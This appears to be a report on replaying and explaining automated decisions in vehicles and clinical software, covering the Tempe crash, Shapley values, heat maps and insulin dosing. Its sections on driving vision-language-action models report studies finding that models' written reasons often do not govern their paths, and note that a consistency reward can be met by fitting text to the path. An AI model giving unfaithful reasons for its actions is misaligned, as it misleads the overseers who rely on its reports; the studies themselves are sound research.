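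*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) adds other causes, such as the order in which waiting tasks run and startup delays that shift the timers. The problem also occurs outside ROS, the robot software described earlier. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019) found it in a platform developed by the car industry. That platform's safeguard covered individual components but not the messages between them.

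In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) played one public driving recording 100 times on each of several processors, into a program that estimates the car's position from lidar. On one AMD processor, every run gave the same position error. On another AMD processor and an Intel one, the error varied noticeably between runs. On a small ARM processor, the program lost track of the position because it could not keep up with the data.

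They solve this by running all the modules in one process, in a fixed order, and stopping the simulated clock until every waiting task has finished. The results were identical across all the runs and processors they tested. Huang and colleagues instead set fixed times for each module to read its inputs and write its outputs, regardless of when it finishes computing in between.

A replay can give the same result every time and still be wrong. This happens if, for example, the planner used image 2 on the road but the replay always gives it image 3. Stopping the clock adds to this risk, because a detector that took 80 milliseconds in the car takes no time in the replay unless someone adds the delay by hand. Sagmeister and colleagues intend their tool for simulation and debugging and do not claim that it makes vehicles on the road more predictable. To reproduce a real drive, the log has to identify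 the image the planner used, and the replay has to follow the log. Alternatively, the vehicle could run with the fixed reading and writing times that Huang and colleagues propose.

A replay can also differ from the original because computers round numbers after each step, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware or even between runs. The differences are usually tiny, but they could change a decision when an output is close to a threshold, for example if a pedestrian probability is 0.4999999 in one run and 0.5000001 in another, and the threshold is 0.5.

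Software also carries over information from earlier cycles, such as the path of each object it is tracking. AutoE2E's model uses 3.5 seconds of past images and 6.4 seconds of the car's past motion. The five seconds of images that J3197 specifies would not be enough to rerun every decision made in those five seconds. To rerun a decision made three seconds before a crash, the model would need images going back to 6.5 seconds before the crash and motion data going back to 9.4 seconds. Some other driving models choose among possible paths partly at random, so rerunning their decisions exactly also requires the stored random seed.

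### Testing a replay against the original

Before testing a new version, people should rerun the original version on the unaltered inputs and compare the result with what the car did. Otherwise, they may mistake a difference caused by the replay for an effect of the new software.

Sagmeister and colleagues built a test system in which every task changed a stored hash in a way that depended on the task's timing and order. They added random delays of up to 20 milliseconds to each task and ran the system 100 times on each of six processors. All 600 runs ended with the same hashes. The test is sensitive, since one task out of order would change the result, but a hash does not show how large a difference is. The test also compares replays only with each other, so it cannot detect the problem of image 2 and image 3.

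The investigator should compare the rerun with the log one stage at a time, in order. If the rerun produces the same detected objects and forecast paths but a different planned path, the cause is probably in the planner's timing, settings or earlier state. Labels such as "pedestrian" should match exactly, but the investigator can set a tolerance for numbers in advance, such as 0.05 m/s² for a brake command.

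One rerun is not enough if the results vary. Suppose the car braked late on the road, and the original software brakes late in 8 of 100 reruns. The fault is real and depends on timing, but a developer who reran the recording only once would have a 92% chance of missing it.

### What a replay screen shows

The developers of AutoE2E released a dashboard called DataModelConsole with their model. It is read-only, so users can look at stored predictions but can't rerun the model from the screen. *AutoE2E* shows these panels:

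- **Cameras.** A mosaic of six synchronised views. An analyst can check whether a pedestrian was visible, and in which camera.
- **Timeline.** Curves of speed, acceleration and yaw, with a slider that moves the other panels to the same moment. A sudden drop in acceleration is a quick way to find where the car braked.
- **Bird's-eye view.** The predicted path next to the one the human driver took. If the predicted path runs through the spot where the driver stopped, the model did not anticipate the stop.
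- **Navigation map.** The roads and the selected route. This helps to distinguish a bad path from a sensible one towards a different destination.
- **Sidebar.** Lists of datasets, experiments and training runs, which connect a strange prediction to the version that made it, and an occupancy browser.

In one published roundabout example, the fine-tuned model's predicted position after five seconds is 6.50 metres from the driver's actual position, and the baseline's is 15.08 metres from it. In the worst example, both versions overshoot because neither predicts that the driver will slow down. The panels make these errors easy to find but do not explain them. The model outputs accelerations and steering but no list of detected objects, so the console cannot show whether the model failed to detect the reason for slowing.

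Foxglove, a widely used viewer for robot data, suits modular systems better. Users build their own screen from panels that share one timeline. An image panel can draw detection boxes on the camera picture, and a 3D panel can show lidar points, tracked objects and the planned path together. A plot panel could show requested braking against actual braking. Another panel displays the exact contents of a message, which is useful when a drawing looks wrong. The state transitions panel is probably the most helpful for labels. It draws a coloured bar that changes whenever a value does. If an object's classification keeps switching, the bar makes this obvious, while in a video of the boxes each switch may last only a few frames.

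### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The ADS was driving while an operator behind the wheel supervised it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked ATG for a playback of the sensor and vehicle data and used it to build a timeline. The table condenses that timeline from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to km/h.

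| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
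| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | No new entry | No new entry | Operator takes the wheel |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, although only those positions showed that she was crossing the road. An object newly labelled "vehicle" had no history, so the software predicted that it would stay still. If the label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the object would travel along its lane, as vehicles usually do. It assigned no goal to anything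 labelled "other". At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the woman would have moved about four metres between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label, but the software then treated her as stationary again.

At 1.2 seconds, the software recognised an emergency, which ATG defined as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then started what ATG called action suppression, holding back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert her that this had begun. ATG said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

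The logged speeds can be used to estimate how the limits affected the outcome. With the limits in place, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, not counting the time the brakes take to respond. Full braking at 1.2 seconds might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made it far less severe.

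The playback shows that radar detected the woman 3.6 seconds before she became visible in the video. In the recordings from both forward-facing cameras, she appears only about 2 seconds before impact, shoes first. Someone with only that footage could reasonably conclude that she came out of the dark too late for the system to stop. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour also found that people could see considerably further there than the recording suggests.

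The speed curve is also misleading. The car slowed from 72 to 65 km/h in the last few seconds because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The software had planned this deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact. An EDR would have stored the slowing but not the reason, so the slowing would look like a late attempt to brake for the woman.

Unlike the driving log, video from the inward-facing camera could show where the operator was looking. She looked down towards the centre console, where she had placed her phone, from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It named ATG's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors.

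Investigators also had to rely on the company under investigation to play back the data. They compared the car's recorded motion with data from separate Volvo control modules, and the two sources agreed, but the Volvo modules did not record the classifications. Access to this kind of data was itself disputed after later crashes involving Cruise and Tesla vehicles.

Both ATG and Volvo then examined what different software would have done. ATG used its September 2018 version, which kept an object's history when the object's label changed and no longer held back braking. ATG reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and would have braked in time to prevent the crash.

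NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, describes this test as a simulation of "the sensor data from the crash". The final report says that ATG simulated the circumstances, including the known positions of the pedestrian. These could be different tests. Feeding the original sensor data to the new version would show whether it could recognise her in the actual radar and lidar returns, whereas a reconstructed scene might have made her easier to detect. The difference matters less for the claim that the car would have stopped, because 88 metres is about twice the distance it needed even under the old limits. ATG also knew about this crash when it made the changes, so passing this test does not show how the new version would handle a different pedestrian.

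Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which ATG's setup had switched off whenever the ADS was driving. Since nobody knew exactly how the woman would have moved, Volvo tried 20 combinations of walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17, because braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Reporting all 20 results is better than reporting one because it shows how much the outcome depends on how she would have moved.

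### Rerunning a clinical model

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new version of its sepsis software would have alerted earlier than 3 a.m. For each past score, an analyst collects only the values the software could have used at that moment, leaving out results that arrived later, such as the blood count in the earlier example, and any later corrections by the laboratory. The analyst then fills gaps the same way the live system does and runs the model. The analyst first checks whether the old version reproduces the old scores, including the 31 at 3 a.m.

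Information from the future can leak into vehicle replays too. The AutoE2E benchmark gives the model a route as an input, but the dataset's makers worked out that route afterwards from the lanes the human driver used. The model therefore gets a hint about the path it is supposed to predict. The developers acknowledge this and do not claim that the route improves accuracy.

Suppose the new version raises an alert at 1 a.m., and the patient's record shows antibiotics at 3:40. The rerun is valid up to 1 a.m. and shows that an earlier alert was possible. It cannot show what treatment at 1:30 would have done, because every later blood pressure and temperature in the record comes from a patient who was not treated until 3:40. This is the same problem as the car that has fallen 4 metres behind its recording, although the car's gap can be calculated from physics. There is no equivalent formula for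 how far earlier treatment would have moved a particular patient's blood pressure.

If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, a rerun may also count that alert as a false alarm. A new version that gives no alert for the same patient would then score better, even though the original alert may have prevented the sepsis.

Hospitals must therefore estimate the effect of an alert by comparing groups of patients, ideally in a randomised trial. Insulin pumps come closer to allowing closed-loop simulation, because researchers have mathematical models of how glucose responds to insulin and meals, so changing a simulated dose changes the next sensor reading. Simulated patients can help developers find unsafe dosing rules before anyone wears the pump, but they can't establish what a different dose would have done for a real person on a particular night.

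## How a model's reasons are computed and shown

Replaying a decision can confirm that the sepsis software gave a patient a score of 31 at 3 a.m., but it doesn't show why the score was that high. Some models are simple enough that the steps of the calculation explain the result. For other models, a second program has to compute an explanation, usually by rerunning the model on altered inputs, or a neural network has to write one in words.

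### Decision trees and rules

A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests, such as whether lactate is above 2 mmol/L and whether systolic blood pressure is below 100. A dashboard can list the tests that led to a patient's result, and for a single tree this list is exactly what the computer did. Hand-written rules are just as easy to display. In the Tempe crash, the car held back braking for one second, and investigators could explain why because engineers had written that delay as a rule.

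Even an exact path through a decision tree can mislead. Suppose a tree first tests whether the patient is over 65, then tests lactate in the same way on both branches. For a 70-year-old with high lactate, the path is "over 65, lactate above 2, high risk". Age made no difference to this result, but most readers would assume it did. Paths also stop being useful when a model has many trees. The Epic sepsis score combines a large set of trees, so no single path explains the score, and nobody at a bedside can read every path.

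### Shapley values

Feature attribution reduces all this to one number per input. The best-known version borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing winnings among cooperating players. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is a group of inputs that excludes *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The sum covers every such group. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* joins the group, and the first is a weight that makes every order of joining count equally.

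Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis from lactate and heart rate. The risk is 0.05 with neither input, 0.20 with lactate alone, 0.10 with heart rate alone and 0.45 with both. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each share is the average of two differences:

| Input | Change if it joins first | Change if it joins second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.25 |
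| Heart rate | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to 0.40, the gap between 0.05 and 0.45, which makes them convenient to draw as bars. But the bars don't show how much of the increase comes from the two inputs acting together, which a clinician might want to know. Separately, the inputs raise the risk by only 0.15 and 0.05. The other 0.20 appears only when both are abnormal, and the formula splits it equally between them.

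With 66 inputs, as in the Epic model, there are 2⁶⁶ groups, or about 74 billion billion, so software uses shortcuts. It can use a fast exact method for tree models, but for other models it usually samples some of the groups. Sampled shares can vary slightly from run to run, so the trace should include the shares shown on screen.

Shapley values describe how the model reached its output, but they don't show how treatment would change the patient's risk. Lactate's share here is 0.25, yet bringing lactate back to normal would lower the model's output by 0.35, from 0.45 to 0.10. The patient's actual risk might not fall at all, because high lactate is mainly a sign of the illness. Models can also learn from what doctors do. If blood-culture orders are among the inputs, an order may raise the score simply because doctors order cultures when they already suspect an infection.

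The shares also depend on what "without lactate" means. Most models can't run with a blank, so the software fills in a reference value, called the baseline. In the example above, the baseline values might come from a typical patient on the ward. Suppose the hospital instead uses a typical feverish emergency patient, whose heart rate matches this patient's but whose lactate is normal. The risk at the baseline is now 0.10. Heart rate's share is zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline, and lactate's share is 0.35. The shares have changed even though the model, the patient and the score haven't, so a dashboard that shows attributions should also show which baseline was used.

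Some software fills the gaps with values from many past patients. If it draws each value separately, it can produce combinations that no patient could have, such as a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic, and the model's output for these combinations means little. If it draws only from patients who resemble this one, an input that the model ignores can receive a share of the credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

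### When two methods disagree

Another example model starts at 0.05, adds 0.30 if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and adds 0.10 if the heart rate is high. It adds the 0.30 only once, even when lactate is high and blood pressure is low, so a patient with all three signs gets 0.45.

One way to explain this output is to remove each input in turn. Removing only lactate or only blood pressure changes nothing, because the other is enough to add the 0.30. Removing heart rate lowers the output by 0.10, so heart rate looks like the only reason. Shapley values give lactate and blood pressure 0.15 each and heart rate 0.10, which puts heart rate last. Both calculations are correct, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the patient's data, may give a third ranking.

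When different methods give conflicting reasons for the same prediction, researchers call it the disagreement problem. To find out how clinicians respond to it, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The software in the study predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early-warning score. For each of two patients, the clinicians saw the top three factors from each of two methods. For one patient, the vital sign that later set off the warning was first on one method's list and missing from the other's. For the other patient, both lists included the vital sign that set off the warning but ranked it differently.

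The clinicians were mostly untroubled, as long as the alert was accurate. Three said conflicting reasons could still lead to the same clinical decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would probably always take an alert seriously, even if its explanation was poor.

However, the researchers chose cases in which the alert was correct, whereas clinicians on a ward don't yet know whether an alert is correct. Most of the hospital stays that the Epic model flagged in Tuttle and colleagues' study were false alarms, so clinicians who tolerate conflicting reasons would often be doing so for a false alarm. Twelve of the 14 also said they trusted a system more when it matched their own thinking, which favours plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Rahman and colleagues think that disagreement can prompt useful scepticism,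 but interviews about a prototype cannot show whether it leads to better decisions.

### Heat maps

For a model that takes images as input, a heat map colours each region by its importance to the output. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Occlusion covers one patch at a time with grey and runs the model again. With 40-pixel patches, a 1920 by 1080 image needs 1,296 runs, which is feasible for an investigator but not for a live display.

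A heat map shows where the network was sensitive but not what it detected there. A red patch over a lung on an X-ray could reflect a collapsed lung or the tube that doctors inserted to treat it. Maps based on gradients can also make a pedestrian look unimportant when the network has detected her with very high confidence, because small changes to her pixels then barely affect the output. Many programs also stretch each map's colours to fill the whole scale, which makes a weak effect look as vivid as a strong one.

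### Counterfactuals, past cases and uncertainty

A counterfactual reason describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the two-input example, suppose the software raises an alert when the risk is above 0.30. With normal lactate the risk would have been 0.10, and with a normal heart rate it would have been 0.20. Either change would have prevented the alert, so the dashboard could truthfully show either as the reason. Software usually picks the smallest change, but there is no obvious way to compare 30 heartbeats a minute with 2 mmol/L of lactate.

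Counterfactuals are easy to understand, but readers can easily mistake them for advice. For example, if a lower heart rate would have prevented an infection alert, giving the patient a beta-blocker would slow the heart and silence the alert without treating the infection. Some counterfactuals are also impossible to act on, such as "if the patient were 20 years younger".

A contrastive reason explains why the system did one thing rather than another. The pedestrian is the reason the car braked rather than carried on, but the reason it braked rather than steered around her might be a van in the next lane. To give the second reason, the software needs the options the planner rejected, which is another argument for logging them.

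Dashboards can also show similar past cases. The software finds the stored patients closest to the current one, often using the network's internal numbers, and displays what happened to them. Patients with similar internal numbers can still differ in something the model never received, such as a recent operation. If three of the five closest patients had sepsis, the estimated risk is 60%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The outcomes shown also depend on how those patients were treated.

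Knowing how uncertain a prediction is helps people judge how much weight to give it, although uncertainty is not a reason for the decision. Six of the clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed asked for information about the certainty of predictions or their potential bias. A probability is calibrated if, among all patients given a risk of 0.30, about 30% turn out to have the condition. Calibration doesn't show whether the training data included many patients like the current one. Developers can get some idea of this by training several copies of a model and comparing their outputs. If five copies all give between 0.41 and 0.48, the prediction is more stable than if they range from 0.10 to 0.80. But the copies learn from the same data and can share its gaps. If that data contains nobody pushing a bicycle across a road, all five may assign a high probability to the wrong answer when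 someone does.

### Testing whether a reason is faithful

A deletion test removes inputs in order of their claimed importance and measures how fast the output changes. In the two-input example, deleting lactate first lowers the predicted risk from 0.45 to 0.10, while deleting heart rate first lowers it only to 0.20, which supports the claim that lactate matters more. Deleting inputs in the claimed order should also change the output faster than deleting them in a random order.

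With images, the test can mislead because a photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data, and this alone may change the output. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) addressed this by removing the supposedly important pixels from the images and retraining the network on the result. If those pixels carried the information, the retrained network should do much worse. Several popular methods were no better than random guessing at finding such pixels. The drawback is that the retrained network is not the one that made the original decision.

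Another test replaces a model's learned weights with random numbers. This erases what the model learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image. A method that fails this test is unsuitable for a crash investigation, even if its heat maps look convincing. Passing proves only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

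### Overlays and attention maps in driving

Most vehicle displays draw boxes around objects and a line for the planned path. As in the earlier left-turn example, the boxes don't distinguish objects that affected the car's decision from those that were merely visible.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions for driving models, sorts objects into groups that an overlay could show in different colours. In one example, a car approaches a green light with a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked car on the right. The light is "active" because the car's motion would differ without it. The pedestrian is "dormant" because she is not affecting the car but could do so within half a second by stepping out. The parked car is a "distractor". Automating these labels is difficult. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose AI model, drafted them for the test set, and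 human reviewers had to correct 46% of the scenes. Most corrections changed an object's group, typically because the model had treated a distractor as a cause.

Attention maps are another common display. Many networks calculate weights that set how much each piece of input contributes to the next step, and software can draw these weights over the camera image. Information that receives a lot of weight can still have little effect on the output, although attention maps look more trustworthy than a heat map computed afterwards because the weights come from inside the model.

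In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) measured attention in a driving model that writes its reasoning before its path. When the model produced the path, 19% of its final-layer attention went to the written reasoning, 27% to text about the car's speed, past motion and route, and less than 2% to the camera images. They also replaced the decision in a closely related model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. That model's driving score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2 out of 100, a much smaller effect than the attention figures would suggest.

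### Models that write a reason alongside a path

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and text, and produce text and a driving path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a prominent example, in which a language model receives the images and the car's recent motion and writes a short reason, such as moving left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane. Then a second network, the "action expert", computes a path for about the next six seconds. It starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into accelerations and steering curvatures. In road tests the whole process took 99 milliseconds, fast enough for driving.

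Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-5, not the drivers, supplied the reasons in the training data. They watched recorded drives, including what the driver did next, and wrote down a likely cause. NVIDIA required the cause to be visible in the two seconds before the decision and tried to exclude superficial causes such as sunny weather. Even with these sensible precautions, a model trained this way learns to write what an observer would say about a manoeuvre, which may not be what determined the model's own path.

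Learning to write reasons seems to improve the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a model of the same size trained only on paths. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning that improves the driving functional. They distinguish it from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model actually chose its action, and a model can have either without the other.

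*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert, which generates the car's path, draws on the language model's stored calculations for the entire sequence, including the images, the car's past motion and the written reason. The written reason can therefore influence the path, but the path can also come directly from the images.

NVIDIA tried to link the model's text to its path through an extra round of training. A program converted each path into simple actions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compared them with the decision in the text. The model earned a reward only if both speed and steering matched. NVIDIA reports that this round improved consistency by 37%. But a model can also earn the reward by fitting its text to the path, instead of basing the path on the text. Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally, showing that consistency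 is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a consistent model may still compute its path without using the text.

They also had an annotator compare the reasons the Alpamayo model gave in 200 scenes before and after this kind of training. The model's paths often improved even where its reasons had stayed the same or become worse. The researchers call the link between reasons and paths inconclusive, which is fair given only 200 scenes.

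### Does the text govern the path?

One way to test whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its planned path is to change the reasoning and check whether the path changes too. Song and colleagues first trained several versions of the same model and scored them in a simulator. The version that wrote its reasoning scored 92.4, one that produced only a path scored 92.6, and one with no reasoning and no cameras scored 92.5. When a reasoning version received no text about the car's speed, past motion and route, its score fell to 79.2.

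They then mirrored the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but didn't change the images. In every output they inspected, the text correctly gave reasons for one direction while the path went in the other. This is strong evidence that the reasoning did not control the path. The scores are weaker evidence, because if a model can score 92.5 without cameras, the test can't contain many moments when driving depends on them, which is when the model's reasoning would matter most.

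In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models trained by other developers. They edited each model's own text, kept everything else the same and measured how far the path moved. Any new wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average movement of the path in metres.

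| Model and test data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, but changing the meaning moved its path only about a fifth as far as removing the cameras did. A small average movement doesn't prove that the text and the path are disconnected, since changing from "slow down" to "keep speed" may move a car only a few metres over the whole path. That is a weaker explanation for ORION's result, because rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

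The researchers also checked whether unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text stated left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. Part of the mismatch may come from the measure, which uses only the end of the path. A car that moves left around a truck on a road that bends right could end up on the right.

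AutoVLA's text and path agree 93% of the time, but rewriting the decision in the text moves the path by only 20 centimetres on the same data. The two could agree because both follow from the driving instruction that the model receives. A dashboard can flag contradictions between text and path, but it shouldn't present agreement as confirmation that the text gives the model's reason for the path.

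Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations never mentioned the erased object, so the models were not simply repeating stock phrases. But the new path did not always follow the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same.

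Chembu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing 13 models. Accuracy on questions about causes was almost uncorrelated with accuracy of the path (−0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, although answers in the wrong format counted as errors. A correlation between models can't show what happens inside any one of them. In one scene only, the researchers also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions, and its path stayed the same. However, the larger experiment by Manalu and colleagues suggests that the model's reasoning text has some influence on its path.

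Training may be able to strengthen the link between a model's written reasons and the path it chooses. Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio that checks whether the scene description, justification, decision and path fit together, and used its scores as a training reward. They report that this improved faithfulness by 4% over existing methods for aligning text and path, and that their model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to edited images of rare situations. By their own argument, the faithfulness score can only rule out bad explanations. The response to edited images is more encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the path follows the text or follows the images directly.

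### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than explanations of opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be as complicated as the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. She also argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as complex ones on tables of meaningful measurements, such as laboratory results.

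*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known medical example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia by adding up one readable term for each input and some for pairs of inputs. The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them so intensively. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Doctors could spot the problem by reading the model, and developers could remove the term. An opaque model could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

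One objection is that readable formulas work for laboratory results but not for cameras, because nobody can read a formula with two million pixels as inputs. Modular driving systems offer a compromise, in which a neural network detects objects and readable rules determine the response. After the Tempe crash, investigators could therefore see that the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever its label for her changed, but not why the label kept changing.

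A written reason could serve a similar purpose if the path had to depend on it. Foutter and colleagues describe an ideal in which each stage receives only the previous stage's output, so the path is based on the written decision alone. This design would guarantee that the text was faithful. But a decision like "slow down for the pedestrian" leaves out her distance, which the car needs to brake correctly. The decision would have to include distances and speeds, which would make it much like an ordinary planner's output.

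A model's size can also make it hard to use. A sum of 66 curves, with extra terms for pairs of variables, is readable in principle, but a nurse with a minute to spare won't read it. Its readability instead benefits the analysts who check the model before it reaches a ward.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) agree that explanations of single predictions are unreliable, but they draw a different conclusion and would rather rely on thorough testing of the model. The clinicians in the Australian study, who cared more about accurate alerts than about accurate reasons, would probably sympathise. But the pneumonia model could have passed a test on past patients even with its asthma term, because the patients with asthma had died less often. Testing on past data can't replace reading the model when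 the data is misleading. For sepsis scores, which use a few dozen ordinary measurements, it seems reasonable to expect a vendor selling an opaque model to show that a readable one trained on the same data performs worse.

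## What clinicians see on the screen

Some people with type 1 diabetes use an open-source program called oref0, which reads a glucose sensor and adjusts an insulin pump. It records a reason for every dosing decision, so a patient, carer or clinician can follow a dose from the sensor to the pump. OpenAPS, the project behind it, says oref0 uses the same simple arithmetic as a pump's built-in dose calculator and no complicated machine learning. A screen can show its whole path to a decision because it is a rule-based controller.

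### One insulin decision, worked through

An insulin pump delivers a slow background flow called the basal rate. Every five minutes, oref0 forecasts the patient's glucose and decides whether to change that rate temporarily, usually for 30 minutes. The basic forecast takes three lines:

- expected change = −(insulin activity × sensitivity × 5)
- deviation = (30 ÷ 5) × (average recent change − expected change)
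- eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin on board × sensitivity) + deviation

Insulin on board is the insulin still active in the body, and insulin activity is how much of it takes effect each minute. Sensitivity is how far one unit lowers glucose. The expected change is how much glucose should change in five minutes from insulin alone, given the insulin activity and sensitivity. The deviation is calculated by assuming that any unexplained rise or fall in glucose over the last 15 minutes will continue for the next 30.

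OpenAPS's *Understanding the output of oref0-determine-basal* prints the inputs and output of one real decision:

| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Current glucose | 110 mg/dL | Latest sensor reading |
| Average change per five minutes | −2.5 mg/dL | Sensor readings from the last 15 minutes |
| Insulin on board and insulin activity | 0 | Pump's dosing history |
| Normal basal rate | 1.1 units per hour | User's settings |
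| Sensitivity | 40 mg/dL per unit | User's settings |
| Target | 117.5 mg/dL | Midpoint of the user's range, 115 to 120 |

With no active insulin, glucose should have stayed flat, so the expected change is 0. The deviation is 6 × −2.5 = −15, and the eventual glucose is 110 − 0 − 15 = 95. This is below 115, so the software calculates how much insulin to hold back. The formula for this appears in a copy of the code that the GitHub user tmecklem saved in August 2017:

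- correction = 2 × (eventual glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity = 2 × (95 − 117.5) ÷ 40 = −1.125 units
- new rate = basal rate + 2 × correction = 1.1 − 2.25 = −1.15 units per hour

The 2 in the correction makes the software cut insulin faster, as a precaution against low glucose. The 2 in the new rate converts a half-hour amount into an hourly rate. A pump can't remove insulin, so oref0 set the rate to zero for 30 minutes. It logged the reason as "Eventual BG 95<115, setting -1.15U/hr", where BG means blood glucose.

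Before reaching this formula, the code checks whether the sensor is calibrating, glucose is low enough to stop all insulin, glucose is rising, or the user has recently taken a meal dose. Each outcome adds different words to the reason, and OpenAPS advises puzzled users to search the code for those words. The reason also includes safety limits. If the forecast had been high, this user's rate could not have gone above 3 units per hour, the lowest of three limits: the pump's own (3), three times the day's highest basal rate (3.9) and four times the current basal rate (4.4).

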